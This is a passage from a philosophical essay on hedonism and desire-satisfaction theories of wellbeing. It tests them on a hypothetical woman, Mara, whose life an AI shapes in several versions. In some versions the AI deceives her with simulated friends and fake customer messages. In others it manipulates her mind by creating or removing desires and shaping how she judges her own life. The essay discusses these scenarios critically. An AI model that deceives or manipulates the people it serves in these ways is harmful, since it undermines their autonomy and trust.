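| Weijers, about 80 students | A stranger, half his life inside, far more pleasure inside | 55% |
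| Hindriks and Douven | The machine, before the pill replaced it | 29% |
| Weijers, 140 online workers | A solitary machine, far more pleasure inside | 42% |
| Weijers, 101 online workers | The same, with family and friends in their own machines | 68% |
| Rowland, 81 online workers | A stranger, equal pleasure inside and outside | 10% |

The samples and wordings differ too much for small differences between rows to be meaningful. But participants choose the machine most often when their real life is in a prison and least often when the machine offers no extra pleasure, as we would expect if people value both pleasure and reality.

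### Two lives that feel the same

Rowland's experiment resembles a version of the argument that several philosophers now prefer. Crisp, in 2006, asked his readers to compare two lives. In life A someone writes a great novel, makes important scientific discoveries, and is brave, witty and loving. Life B contains exactly the same experiences from beginning to end, but an experience machine produces them all. Eden Lin defended this way of using the machine in 2016. The argument becomes:

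1. If hedonism is true, two lives that feel exactly the same are equally good for the people who live them.
2. Lives A and B feel exactly the same.
3. Life A is better for the person who lives it than life B is.
4. So hedonism is false.

Nobody in this version has to give up their current life, so a preference for the status quo can't explain our judgment. We also judge directly which life is better for the person living it, so we don't have to infer this from which life people would refuse.

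The Internet Encyclopedia objects that reality has become a "freebie", because choosing it means giving up no pleasure. Someone who is 99% sure that hedonism is true should still choose the real life, A, over B, because A is just as pleasant and has a 1% chance of being better. Choosing A therefore doesn't show that they reject hedonism. This is a fair complaint about Rowland's survey, which forced people to pick one life, although most of those who picked reality explained that it matters in itself and only one said that it made no difference. The complaint has less force against Crisp and Lin, who ask which life is better, because someone can think that A might be better without thinking that it is.

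In another version, a machine records every experience in A's real life, plays the recording to B, and adds a moment of mild pleasure at the end. Hedonists must say that B had the better life. Many people still find that hard to believe, even though preferring A's life means giving up some pleasure.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgments distort the comparison. The person in life A contributes something to the world and the person in life B contributes nothing, so perhaps we admire the person in life A and mistake our admiration for a judgment that she is better off. Shelly Kagan's example of a deceived businessman is less open to this objection. In one life his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, and in the other they pretend to for their own gain. He could run the same firm equally well in both lives, but he still seems worse off in the second.

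### How hedonists reply

Crisp, who invented the comparison, thinks that hedonists can answer it. His reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is that the anti-hedonist intuition is useful but inaccurate. Aiming directly at pleasure tends to spoil it, so people will probably enjoy life more if they believe that books, games and friends are worth having for their own sake. We should therefore expect happy people to have anti-hedonist intuitions even if hedonism were true.

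Crisp's reply shows that hedonists can accommodate the intuition, but not that the intuition is wrong, since many true beliefs are also useful. It gives hedonists a way to keep their view if they already have good reason to believe it.

Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the ones that seem to conflict with it. On his account, we come to want real friends and real successes because they have usually made us happier than fake ones. We keep that desire even in an imaginary case where the fake would be just as pleasant, as someone once burned by a stove may avoid it even when it is cold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this argument depends on psychological hedonism, the claim that only pleasure motivates us, and that people who turn down the more pleasant life seem to be counterexamples. But it accepts a weaker version, on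 which pleasure explains part of our reluctance to enter the machine.

If Silverstein is right, we would dislike the machine whether or not contact with reality was good for us, so our dislike wouldn't be evidence for or against hedonism. The main argument for hedonism relies on the experience requirement, which people deny when they say that the deceived businessman is worse off.

Bramble replies that the machine would not deliver what Nozick promised. He doubted that its fake friends would be convincing because artificial intelligence in 2016 had crude language, faces and gestures. He also worries that altering your memories enough to make the machine's world convincing might end your life and start someone else's. The Internet Encyclopedia answers that the thought experiment rules out both problems by stipulation. So does Mara's case, where her feelings stay at 8 in every version. The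 AI might not have to alter her memory if it replaced her friends with simulations one at a time.

Another reply relies on externalism, the view that what a mental state is about depends partly on facts outside the person's head. On this view, really writing a novel and seeming to write one are different experiences, even if nobody could tell them apart from the inside, so a hedonist might value them differently. But the Stanford Encyclopedia asks why the outside world could change a person's experience, but not their wellbeing, without their noticing. Hedonists who accept that it can change experience in this way have little reason to deny that it can change wellbeing too.

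### When other people are in the machine too

Nozick also imagined everyone you care about floating in the tank with you, while the machine gives each of you a matching part of one illusion. He thought this was less objectionable than being alone, but still objectionable, because we want a reality that is both shared and actual. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that the people inside might make genuine choices and talk to one another in the ordinary way, but that this probably wouldn't satisfy many of hedonism's critics.

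But some of what happens in a shared virtual world is real. If Mara and a friend in the next tank play virtual chess, they have really played chess. If he tells her that his mother has died and she comforts him, she has really comforted him. Conversations, promises and games need people and rules, and the virtual world has both. It has no real wood or water, so if Mara believes she has built a boat that could carry her across the estuary, she is wrong, however many other people there admire it.

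Her knowledge of the estuary depends on how the simulation works. If the simulated tides follow the moon as the real ones do, much of what she learns about them is also true outside the tank. If the AI made the tides up, she is studying its invention. Nozick's complaint about a man-made reality applies much more clearly to the second case.

It also matters whether Mara knows where she is. De Brigard (2025) cites Second Life, an online virtual world, as a place where people find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. This is a poor parallel to the tank, because Second Life's users know that they are using it. Someone who builds a house there and knows it is virtual has no false belief about it. If Mara knew that her boats were virtual and enjoyed building them anyway, she wouldn't be deceived, though she still wouldn't have the wooden boats she wanted.

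### Which of Mara's lives the objection affects

The deceived version is effectively an experience machine. Crisp and Lin recommend comparing lives that feel exactly the same, as the deceived and participating versions do. If their argument works, the deceived life is worse, and a hedonist who scores both at 480 has missed something. A desire theorist would say the hedonist missed that Mara's friendships and successes never came about. Some hybrid theorists would discount her pleasure because she takes it in things that aren't true.

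The comparison life scores 60 points lower on the hedonist's count, so here Mara has to give up some pleasure to get reality. It is the better life only if its real friends, boats and knowledge are worth more than those 60 points, or more than one point a year. The thought experiment doesn't show whether they are. Around half of Weijers's students recommended a machine that was vastly more enjoyable than reality, and almost none of Rowland's participants chose one that was no more enjoyable. One point in ten is a small gain in pleasure, so many of the same people would probably prefer the comparison life, but nobody has asked them.

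In the passive version, Mara's friends and boats are real and she has no false beliefs about them. Only the first of Nozick's three reasons clearly applies, that people want to do things, because the AI does them for her. The AI works much like his result machine, except that the results may be better than any she could have produced. So this reason counts against her life only if she wanted to build the boats herself.

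The experience machine objection hardly applies to the participating version, because an AI that fetches timber and explains tides on request does not replace real life with simulated experience, any more than a good library does.

The created-desire and lowered-desire versions are harder to place, because Mara really does see the coloured lights and eat the soup. These lives are closer to Hindriks and Douven's pill than to Nozick's tank, since the AI has changed her attitude to the world around her but left that world real. If something is wrong with these lives, it has to do with how she came to want such odd things, or to want so little.

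## Desire-satisfaction theories

Desire-satisfaction theories hold that a life goes well for someone to the extent that she gets what she wants. On this view, Mara's deceived life goes worse for her because she wants close friends and has none.

### Adding up desires

Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, reduces this family of theories to two claims. Only the satisfaction of a person's desires makes her better off in itself, and only their frustration makes her worse off. Each benefit or harm is proportional to the strength of the desire. Daniel Pallies, in *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires*, gives the example of someone who has planted tulips and wants them to have survived the winter. If they have, her life is going better for her, and the more she wants it, the bigger the improvement.

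Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, states the simplest version exactly. Any desire that isn't satisfied is frustrated. Over a whole life:

wellbeing = total strength of satisfied desires − total strength of frustrated desires

The sum includes only basic desires, in which a person wants something for its own sake. Heathwood wants to turn on his CD player only because he wants to hear the Pixies, so if the player lights up but no music comes out, he gains nothing. Most of Mara's requests are like this. She asks for oak planks because she wants to build a boat, and the planks by themselves add nothing to her score.

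A person can be badly wrong about whether her desires are satisfied. If parents had to choose between wrongly believing that their living, happy child was dead and wrongly believing that their dead child was alive and happy, many would choose the first. The second mistake would feel much better, but these parents want their child to be alive and happy, and the child is alive only in the first case. On a desire theory, the first mistake therefore leaves them better off in this respect, though years of grief would frustrate other desires, which would count against this gain.

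The example illustrates what satisfaction means more clearly than it supports the theory. A loving parent would accept a worse life for herself to keep her child alive, so her preference doesn't prove that the first mistake is better for her.

### Why wanting might matter

The main argument for desire theories comes from the philosopher Peter Railton. He wrote in 1986 that what is good in itself for a person must connect with what she would find "in some degree compelling or attractive", at least if she were rational and aware. Wanting something is the most obvious way of finding it attractive, so it seems that what is good for her must depend on what she wants. If the AI gave Mara an excellent education in opera and she felt nothing for opera in sixty years, it is hard to believe that it was good for her all along.

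This argument suggests that nothing can benefit Mara unless it appeals to her, but the desire theory also needs everything that appeals to her to benefit her. A hybrid theorist could accept the first claim and deny the second. Railton's condition that she be rational and aware is also compatible with theories based on what she would want if she knew more.

Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes another argument. Getting what you want seems to be at least one good thing, so we can propose that it is the only one and see whether the proposal survives the objections. A hedonist can argue in the same way for pleasure, but the desire theorist claims some advantages. The experience machine is less of a problem for her. Someone who knows pleasure well and still wants other things more is plausibly better off getting those things. Nearly everyone wants friendship and knowledge, which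 would explain why they seem to be good for everyone.

### Why granted requests are not enough

Mara never asks the AI for some of the things she wants. She might want her brother to forgive her for missing their mother's funeral, but be too ashamed to tell anyone, including the AI. She might hope the curlews will come back to the estuary, but never realize that the AI could help.

The AI may also only appear to do what it is asked. In the deceived version, Mara asks for help finding customers, and delighted messages that seem to come from customers start to arrive. She thinks the AI has found her customers, but nobody has bought a boat.

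An AI can defeat other desires by trying to satisfy them. Suppose Mara wants to take a boat out through the harbour mouth unaided, and asks the AI to make sure she manages it. If it corrects the rudder, she gets through, but not unaided. Or suppose she wants her neighbour Tom to choose her as a friend. If the AI pays him to spend time with her, or alters his mood whenever she walks in, she has his company, but he hasn't chosen her as a friend.

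Jon Elster's *States that are essentially by-products* (2016), a chapter first published in the 1980s, describes a related group of cases. Trying to bring about some states, such as spontaneity, prevents them, so they can arise only as by-products of actions with some other aim. Elster was writing about deliberate attempts in general, whereas Mara's problem is with a helper's attempts. She can try as hard as she likes to get through the harbour mouth, as long as nobody else ensures that she succeeds.

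An AI that understood this could still be useful. Mara can ask it to leave the rudder alone, and it can do so without defeating any of her desires. It can also mention that Tom walks his dog along the sea wall at seven. Whether that is too much help depends on what she wants. If she wants Tom to like her for herself, the tip does no harm, but if she wants a friendship that no machine helped arrange, she can no longer have one with Tom.

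### Mara's score

To score her lives, we need to assign strengths to her desires. The figures below are invented, and each applies to a single year. "Small comforts" are things like music and a warm room. In the comparison life she gets only half of them, so the gains and losses from small comforts cancel out.

| What Mara wants | Participating | Deceived | Passive, wants to do things herself | Passive, wants only the results | Comparison |
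|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close friendships | +9 | −9 | −9 | +9 | +9 |
| Wooden boats | +6 | −6 | −6 | +6 | +6 |
| Knowledge of the estuary | +5 | −5 | −5 | +5 | +5 |
| Pleasant days | +8 | +8 | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| Small comforts | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | −8 | −8 | 32 | 28 |

If nothing changes over the 60 years, multiplying every total by 60 leaves the order the same. The totals measure strength of desire rather than pleasure, so they can't be meaningfully compared with the hedonist's 480.

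The participating life does best, with the comparison life close behind. The deceived life scores 36 a year less than the comparison life, although a hedonist ranks it higher. On these figures the deceived life is bad for her, even though it feels wonderful throughout. Whether it is bad for her depends on the strengths we chose for her desires and on the details of the simulation. If the simulated tides follow the real ones, she does learn about the estuary, and the total rises to 2. But the deceived life will rank below the comparison life as long as she wants friends, boats and knowledge much more than she wants the occasional comfort she is refused.

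The passive life has two columns because its score depends on whether Mara wants to do things herself or only wants the results. The two scores differ by 40, though the AI does the same things in both cases.

Friendship is the hardest of the three to hand over to the AI. People who have exchanged letters with the AI for years may be fond of a correspondent who isn't Mara. If so, Mara lacks close friends even if she wants only the results, and her total falls from 32 to 14, well below the comparison life.

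### Whose life the desire is about

Most desire theorists think the simple theory counts too many desires. In Parfit's best-known example, you meet a stranger whose disease people believe is fatal, and you strongly want him to recover. He does, but you never meet him again or hear about it. On the simple theory, his recovery makes your life better. In Shelly Kagan's example, a fan of prime numbers hopes that the number of atoms in the universe is prime. If it is, the simple theory counts that as good for him too.

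Parfit suggested that a desire theorist could count only desires about one's own life. Under Mark Overvold's test for such desires, a desire counts only if what the person wants could not be the case at a given time unless she existed at that time. The stranger could recover even if you didn't exist, so your desire for his recovery doesn't count. Mara's desire to build boats counts because she has to exist to build them.

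Overvold's test is too strict. As Heathwood points out, some people want their team to win as intensely as they want anything for themselves, and it is odd to deny that a victory is good for them. The test also excludes a parent's desire for her child to be alive and happy, since the child could be both after the parent dies.

Heathwood's preferred solution is to require awareness. Your life improves only if you find out that the stranger has recovered, and the football fan benefits because he watches the match. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, defends a version on which the person must be aware, at the same time, that she wants something and that she has it. Awareness here implies truth, as knowledge does, so nobody can be aware of having friends she doesn't have. The deceived Mara's simulated friends therefore don't count toward her wellbeing.

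Her score could still rise if frustration also has to come to her notice before it harms her. Her missing friends, boats and knowledge then each count as 0 instead of a loss, and her total goes from −8 to 12. This is less than half the comparison life's score, but her life is no longer a bad one. However, an awareness requirement also implies that an affair you never discover can't harm you by frustrating your desire for a faithful spouse, and that a parent who wrongly thinks her child is dead gains nothing from the child's being alive. Some philosophers would rather accept that the stranger's recovery benefits you than accept these implications.

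### When the desire and its object must coincide

Desires also change. Suppose someone has wanted for years to go skydiving on her fortieth birthday, but comes to dread it as the day approaches. It would be strange to make her jump for her own good just because she has wanted to do it for longer than she has feared it.

Heathwood's 2005 theory handles the case by holding that a person benefits from getting something only while she still wants it. How long she wanted it beforehand makes no difference. This also deals with what Henry Sidgwick called "Dead Sea apples", things we want badly and stop wanting once we have them. If Mara spends a year longing for a brass sextant and loses interest as she unwraps it, getting it does not benefit her.

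The requirement can exclude too much. If the reluctant skydiver will spend the next thirty years wishing she had jumped, perhaps she should jump, for the sake of desires she doesn't yet have. Heathwood suggests the best theory might ignore desires about the future but count desires about the present and the past. Mariqueo-Russell thinks desire theorists must accept some extra complexity to weigh fleeting and long-standing desires sensibly.

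This choice matters a lot for Mara. If only present desires count, the trouble with her lowered-desire life is that an AI that removes her wish for friends also removes her frustration at not having any.

### Wanting and being drawn

In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) thinks a desire matters to wellbeing only if its object genuinely attracts you, meaning that you view it with some enthusiasm. You can also want something in a behavioural sense, by being disposed to try to get it, but he thinks this is not enough. He counts almost every kind of desire that meets his condition, including desires about other people.

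In ordinary life, what you most want in the behavioural sense can differ from what attracts you. Suppose you and a friend are both longing for the last slice of pizza, and you tell her you're full so that she will take it. In the behavioural sense, you most wanted her to have it, since you chose that and would choose it again. But you were attracted to eating it yourself, so you made a sacrifice, as common sense would say. Similarly, a smoker who gets through his first month without a cigarette has done what he most wanted, in the behavioural sense, at every moment, and has had a miserable month.

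Heathwood's restriction also excludes mere compulsion. Warren Quinn imagined a man compelled to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want to listen to anything, and nothing about a working radio appeals to him, so it is hard to see how turning one on does him any good. Suppose Mara is similarly compelled to ask the AI for the tide tables every ten minutes, though nothing about them appeals to her. On Heathwood's view, the AI doesn't make her life better by granting these requests.

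The restriction makes wellbeing harder to measure. Economists have often preferred the behavioural sense of desire because choices reveal desires of that kind. An AI that inferred Mara's desires from her choices would have the same advantage, but it might also make the same mistake and give her more of whatever she chose, whether or not it attracted her.

The restriction may also exclude too much. Suppose a being that pursues goals with no enthusiasm wins a game of chess. If winning is good for it, then merely behavioural desires matter too. Heathwood answers that people who think the win is good for it are probably picturing Spock from *Star Trek*, who does have feelings. A being that truly lacked feelings would win the way IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did, and would not mind losing.

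### The man who counts grass

The philosopher John Rawls imagined a talented man whose one aim is to count blades of grass. The simple theory implies that his life is going extremely well for him if he wants this strongly enough and spends his days doing it, which many people find impossible to accept.

The general objection to the desire theory is that satisfying some desires does not make a person better off, whereas the theory implies that there are no such defective desires. Heathwood replied in 2005 that "bad for you" is ambiguous. Something is bad for you in itself if a life that contains it is worse than an otherwise identical life without it. It is bad for you all things considered if you would have been better off without it, given everything it leads to. Drinking from a polluted river because you are thirsty is bad for you all things considered, since the water will make you ill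 and the illness will frustrate many other desires. But if you were going to die a few minutes later anyway, the drink would only have done you good.

This answer works for the river and for someone who skips the dentist, but not for the grass-counter, who by stipulation never gets bored, falls ill or regrets the counting. Heathwood replies that lives can rank high or low on more than one scale. The grass-counter's life is low in excellence and achievement, and we are right to find it disappointing, but it is not low in wellbeing. If we locked him out of the park for his own good, we would harm him.

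Heathwood supports this by imagining himself in a dentist's waiting room, relishing the piped music, next to a twin who is listening just as eagerly to a Mozart piano concerto. The twin has better taste, but if he is no better off during that hour, the worth of what we want seems to make no difference to how much good it does us.

An hour of bad music is easier to accept than a lifetime of counting grass, though, and Heathwood's reply about the locked park doesn't favour desire theories in particular. If the man enjoys counting, a hedonist will also say that we harm him by stopping him. A better test is a man who doesn't enjoy it. Eden Lin, in *Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare*, argues that a desire matters to wellbeing exactly when, and because, something about its object attracts the person. On this view, if the man counts compulsively and without interest,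 satisfying his desire doesn't benefit him. Donald Bruckner had set a stricter requirement, that the person be able to describe the object in a way that makes its attraction clear to others.

Suppose the counting does attract him, but his memory is so poor that he never notices he is doing it. He would rather keep counting than stop to take a medicine that would restore his memory and his capacity for enjoyment. The simple theory implies that he is better off without the medicine if it would bring him no stronger desires, yet few people would leave a brother in that condition. A desire theorist can avoid this conclusion by requiring that the person be aware that his desire is satisfied, but that brings the theory much closer to hedonism.

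### Where desire theories meet hedonism

Heathwood defended the simple theory against the grass-counter objection, but he thought it was probably false because of remote desires like the one about the stranger. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006), he replaces it with a theory on which a person benefits when she wants something for its own sake and believes she has it. He then argues that this theory is the same as the best form of hedonism.

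The argument depends on what pleasure is. Heathwood starts from an attitude account like Feldman's and analyses the attitude in terms of desire and belief:

a person is pleased that something is so = she wants it to be so, for its own sake, and believes that it is so

If the analysis is right, adding up someone's pleasures is the same as adding up the desires she believes are satisfied, each weighted by strength.

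Heathwood answers three apparent counterexamples. He once wanted Froot Loops, a sugary cereal he had loved as a child, and hated them when he got them. He replies that he stopped wanting the taste at the first mouthful, so he never wanted it while believing he was getting it. When his wife unexpectedly massaged his shoulders, he enjoyed something he hadn't been wanting, but he says he wanted it as soon as it began. He also wanted to floss and knew he was flossing, but took no pleasure in it. He explains that he wanted to floss only for the sake of his teeth.

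These replies are reasonable, but Quinn's man with the radios shows that the analysis also needs Heathwood's later restriction to genuine attraction. The man may want a radio on for its own sake, in the behavioural sense, and know that it is on, without being pleased. The two theories also remain distinct for anyone who thinks pleasure is a feeling tone rather than an attitude.

If Heathwood is right, Mara's deceived and participating lives are equally good for her, because in both she believes she has friends and boats. The less pleasant comparison life is worse for her than either, as it was under Bentham's theory. Heathwood accepts that deception doesn't make her life worse for her, but he thinks a deceived life can be high in wellbeing and still rate poorly on other scales, such as dignity and achievement.

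The passive version becomes harder to imagine. Mara knows that the AI builds the boats, so if she badly wants to build them herself, she knows she isn't getting what she wants. On Heathwood's analysis of displeasure, which mirrors his analysis of pleasure, having that desire and knowing it is unmet is the same as being displeased. Her feelings can stay at 8 only if she has enough other pleasures to make up for this, or if she has stopped minding who does the work.

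People who reject the verdict on the deceived life can add a truth requirement, so that being pleased about something counts for more, or counts only, when it is true. Heathwood points out that a hedonist can add this as easily as a desire theorist can. On both theories, Mara's deceived life is then worse than her participating one. On this view, the dispute about her deceived life is over whether the world has to match her beliefs, and a hedonist and a desire theorist could take the same side.

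## Desires the AI has created or lowered

On the simple desire theory, it doesn't matter where a desire came from. An AI that controls Mara's mind can therefore raise her score either by satisfying more of her existing desires or by making her want more of the things it can provide. Parfit described the second method in 1984, using the example of an injected drug rather than an AI.

### The addict's sum

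Parfit asks you to suppose that you accept a summative desire theory, which adds up all of your desires, and that he offers to make your life better by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You always can, because he will give you a lifetime's supply. The injections don't feel like much either, and you spend the rest of each day as you do now.

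Suppose your ordinary desires in a year have a total strength of 100. You satisfy 80 and leave 20 unmet, so your year scores 80 − 20 = 60. An addictive craving of strength 10, satisfied every morning, adds 10 × 365 = 3,650. You have a weak desire not to be an addict, which is unmet and subtracts 2. Your year now scores 3,708, about sixty times as much as before.

Part of that enormous gain comes from the way we counted. The craving counts 365 times, while a standing desire, such as wanting your children to be well, counts only once. If we count every desire once a day, the ordinary year scores 60 × 365 = 21,900 and the addict's scores 24,820. A 13% gain is less implausible, but it is still a gain, even though Parfit has only given you a need and then met it. He thinks this does you no good, and you can agree without being a hedonist.

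One reply is that the addict isn't really attracted to what he craves. He is like the man who is compelled to turn on radios, and Heathwood's later theory would exclude his craving for the same reason. This reply may well be right about Parfit's example, but it doesn't help with Mara's created-desire life, because the coloured lights do attract her.

In that life, the AI has also removed her desires for friends, boats and knowledge of the estuary. Her desires for pleasant days and small comforts remain, at the invented strengths of 8 and 4 from the last section. If her desire for the day's lights has a strength of 10, she scores 22, compared with 28 for the comparison life. But the AI controls the strength of that desire. If it is above 16, her life scores higher than the comparison life, and if it is above 20, her life also scores higher than the participating one. On the simple theory,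 an AI aiming for the best life for Mara could ignore her friends and keep strengthening her desire for the lights.

### Preferences about a whole life

Parfit rejects the proposal that we ignore any desire a person would prefer not to have. This would exclude the addict's craving, but it would also exclude the intense desire of someone in agony not to be in that state. They would prefer not to have this desire, since the state wouldn't be painful if they didn't mind it. We would then have to conclude that the agony can't be bad for them.

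Parfit's solution is to count only global preferences, which are about someone's whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. The addict's desire for this morning's injection is local, so it doesn't count. His preference not to be addicted is global, and he formed it after taking all such mornings into account. As Heathwood puts the view, the best life for someone is the one they most want to lead, even if another life would contain more satisfaction.

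The global theory also deals with a case much like the oyster's. Parfit imagines choosing between fifty superb years and a life of indefinite length that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures a day. A summative theory favours the second life if it is long enough. Parfit would prefer the fifty years, and on the global theory this preference makes them better for him.

But Parfit stipulates that the addict would prefer not to be addicted whichever way his life went, and Mara's preferences need not be stable in this way. At twenty she would be appalled by the idea of spending her life looking at coloured lights. By forty she may think it a wonderful life and pity people who build boats, because the AI has changed her global preferences along with her local ones. When Parfit was choosing between a party and *King Lear*, he suggested resolving conflicting preferences by asking which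 choice he would be gladder to have made. That test could favour the lights, because an AI can make Mara very glad to have spent her life looking at them.

### When the AI shapes her verdict on her life

Surveys of wellbeing often ask people how satisfied they are with their lives overall, on a scale from 0 to 10. Some philosophers think that wellbeing consists in a judgment of this kind, at least if the person makes it under the right conditions. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant argues that this view is the same as Parfit's global desire theory, because you can only evaluate your life as a whole by comparing how it is going with how you want it to go.

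Mara's deceived life looks like a counterexample, since she is satisfied with it although it isn't what she wants. Plant replies that each theory comes in two forms. A life-satisfaction theorist can require correct information, as Sumner does, and a desire theorist can require only the belief that one's desires are satisfied, as Heathwood did in 2006. This reply is fair, but it means the two theories coincide only when we compare matching forms.

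Plant then argues against both. If your own verdict settles how well your life is going, you can make it go perfectly by deciding that it does. Plant calls this automaximisation, and has done it himself as an easy precaution in case the theory is true. You may need a reason for your verdict, but on this theory nobody else can tell you what counts as a good one, so you could pick the fact that two is a prime number.

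He also objects that a dog can't assess its life as a whole. The theory therefore implies that a dog has no wellbeing, and that setting it on fire would not make its life worse for it.

Most people would find automaximisation hard to do sincerely. A man who hates his job and misses his children can rate his life "ten out of ten" without believing it. An AI that controls Mara's mind can remove this difficulty by making her believe that her life is a ten.

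Suppose an AI has shaped Mara's opinion of her life since she was twenty, and at forty she rates her life 10 out of 10. Sumner's theory can discount this rating because it requires a person's endorsement of her life to be her own, formed in the normal way and without manipulation. But Mara has no other current opinion of her life to use instead. We could use the last opinion she formed for herself, but then what she thought at twenty would determine how well the next sixty years go for her. Or we could ask what she would think if the AI had never interfered, which would make her wellbeing depend on a judgment she never makes.

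### Leaving out the new desires

Another way to protect Mara is to count only the desires she will have whichever option is chosen. The online essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a pill that would make a happy person abandon her career, her goals and the people she loves, and leave her with higher wellbeing by every subjective measure. According to the essay, the pill could be worse for her if she would prefer not to take it. Her new desires would exist only if she took the pill, so on this approach satisfying them is no reason to take it.

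This gives a sensible result for Parfit's addict. The craving is not counted because it exists only if he has the injection. His other desires stay the same, and he is slightly worse off because he dislikes being an addict.

But unmet desires also don't count if they are new. Suppose the AI gives Mara a desperate longing to be a great singer but doesn't change her voice. Her misery would still count against her life, since she already wanted to avoid misery, but her failure as a singer wouldn't.

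The repair also runs into difficulty when the AI removes desires. Mara wants friends throughout the comparison life, but in the created-desire life she stops wanting them soon after she turns twenty. For most of her life, the only desires she has in both cases are for pleasant days and small comforts. If we count only those, the created-desire life scores 12 and the comparison life 8, so the repair favours the kind of intervention by the AI that it was meant to discourage.

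We can avoid this by also counting Mara's desires at twenty for the rest of her life, even after she loses them. Her old desires for friends, boats and knowledge then go unmet in the created-desire life, which lowers its score to 12 − 20 = −8, while the comparison life scores 28. But Heathwood's 2005 theory ruled out counting lost desires because of cases like the reluctant skydiver's.

The German philosopher Christoph Fehige proposed a more drastic repair in 1998. In his example, we paint the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and give a woman named Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Kate now has a new, satisfied desire, but we don't seem to have done her any good. Fehige concluded that a satisfied desire is no better than no desire, while a frustrated one is worse than none, a view he called antifrustrationism.

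On Fehige's view, Mara gains nothing from the lights, however strongly she wants them, while her failure as a singer lowers her wellbeing. But he applied the principle to every desire, old or new, so her friendships also add nothing beyond sparing her the frustration of wanting friends and having none. Nobody's wellbeing can rise above zero, and an AI could bring Mara's to that level by removing every desire it wasn't sure of satisfying.

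A less drastic version would apply Fehige's rule only to desires that somebody has created, but other people helped to create most of our desires. Mara may have started to love boats because an uncle let her sand one when she was nine. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence from psychology and economics that people form many of their preferences by acting, using tools and dealing with others. Even asking someone what she prefers can affect the answer. People view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die, although the odds are the same.

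If the uncle's influence is harmless and the AI's is not, the reason can't simply be that the AI caused a desire, because the uncle did too. Kanwal and Tran want AI developers to ensure that changes in people's values are coherent, well informed and free of manipulation, and that people endorse them on reflection. These are design aims rather than a theory of wellbeing, but they separate the two cases. The uncle let Mara find out what working on a boat was like, and she could have decided that she hated it. The AI didn't show her anything about the lights that made them worth wanting. The test of reflective endorsement is less useful here, because an AI that can create a desire in someone can presumably also make them endorse it.

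### Which Mara decides

All these repairs run into a question that also comes up without AI. In a 2006 paper, the philosopher Krister Bykvist imagined someone who will wish she were single if she marries, and wish she were married if she doesn't. He argued that we should judge each life by how she would feel about it while living it, and that how she would feel about it if she never lived it is irrelevant to whether she should choose it for her own sake.

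Under Bykvist's principle, we can ignore what Mara would have thought of the coloured lights at forty if she had kept her boats, because in that case she would never have lived with the lights. The principle alone doesn't exclude the horror she feels at twenty, because she does go on to live with them.

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) suggests that someone whose values will change should decide using a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. This is a theory of rational choice, but we can also use it to compare lives. Suppose Mara would give the life of lights 0 out of 10 at twenty but gives it 10 later on, and both opinions have equal weight. The average is 5. If she would give the comparison life 9 at both ages, its average is 9, so it ranks well above the life of lights.

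This result holds only if the scale has a maximum. If the AI can strengthen her later enthusiasm without limit, it can raise that enthusiasm to 20, at which point the lights average 10 and win. Averaging therefore protects the twenty-year-old only if we limit how much any one self can contribute, and we would need a reason for the limit that doesn't just assume the lights are bad.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) deals with a practical version of the problem, in which people change their moral judgments about who should receive a donated kidney. The paper distinguishes legitimate changes, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it may ignore. The AI should use the later judgment if people have thought the cases through and reached a settled view. By this standard, Mara's opinion at forty doesn't carry more authority just because it is more recent. We would have reason to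 listen to her if she had spent years among boatbuilders and concluded that she preferred looking at lights, but in the created-desire version she simply woke up wanting to look at them.

### Wanting less

In the life where her desires have been lowered, Mara has everything she still wants. How well she is doing depends on whether we keep using the simple theory's sum or switch to the proportion of her desires that are satisfied. The table uses the same invented strengths as before and counts only the desires she has at the time.

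| Life | Satisfied | Frustrated | Sum | Proportion satisfied | Fehige's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participating | 32 | 0 | 32 | 100% | 0 |
| Comparison | 30 | 2 | 28 | 94% | −2 |
| Created-desire, with lights at 10 | 22 | 0 | 22 | 100% | 0 |
| Lowered-desire | 12 | 0 | 12 | 100% | 0 |

The lowered-desire life is by far the worst if we add up desire satisfaction. Its total is 20 a year lower than the participating life's, or 1,200 lower over sixty years, even though she never has an unmet desire. It is perfect if we measure the proportion of her desires that are satisfied, and so ranks above the comparison life, in which she sometimes goes without a small comfort.

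Plato's *Gorgias* contains an early version of this dispute. Callicles says that a person who wants to live well should let his desires grow as large as possible and then satisfy them all. Socrates asks whether people who need nothing are happy. Callicles answers that if they were, stones and corpses would be happiest.

Callicles was right that wellbeing can't depend only on the proportion of desires satisfied. By that measure, someone who wants one bowl of soup and gets it is as well off as someone who wants friends, work and knowledge and gets all three. But his advice to let desires grow and satisfy them would make Parfit's addict better off, because each satisfied craving adds to the sum. An AI could raise the sum by adding desires that are easy to satisfy, or the proportion by removing difficult ones.

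Measuring wellbeing by the proportion of desires satisfied, weighted by strength, doesn't solve the problem of the addict. Before the injection, his desires have a total strength of 100, of which 80 is satisfied. The injection adds a satisfied craving of strength 10 and an unsatisfied desire not to be addicted of strength 2. The proportion rises from 80% to 90 out of 112, or about 80.4%. A craving that is sure to be satisfied raises the proportion for anyone who doesn't already have nearly everything he wants.

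### Sour grapes

In real life, people often lower their desires because they can't get what they want. Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Like the fox's, an adaptive preference has changed to fit what is available, without the person noticing. Elster distinguished this from the case of a Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want less.

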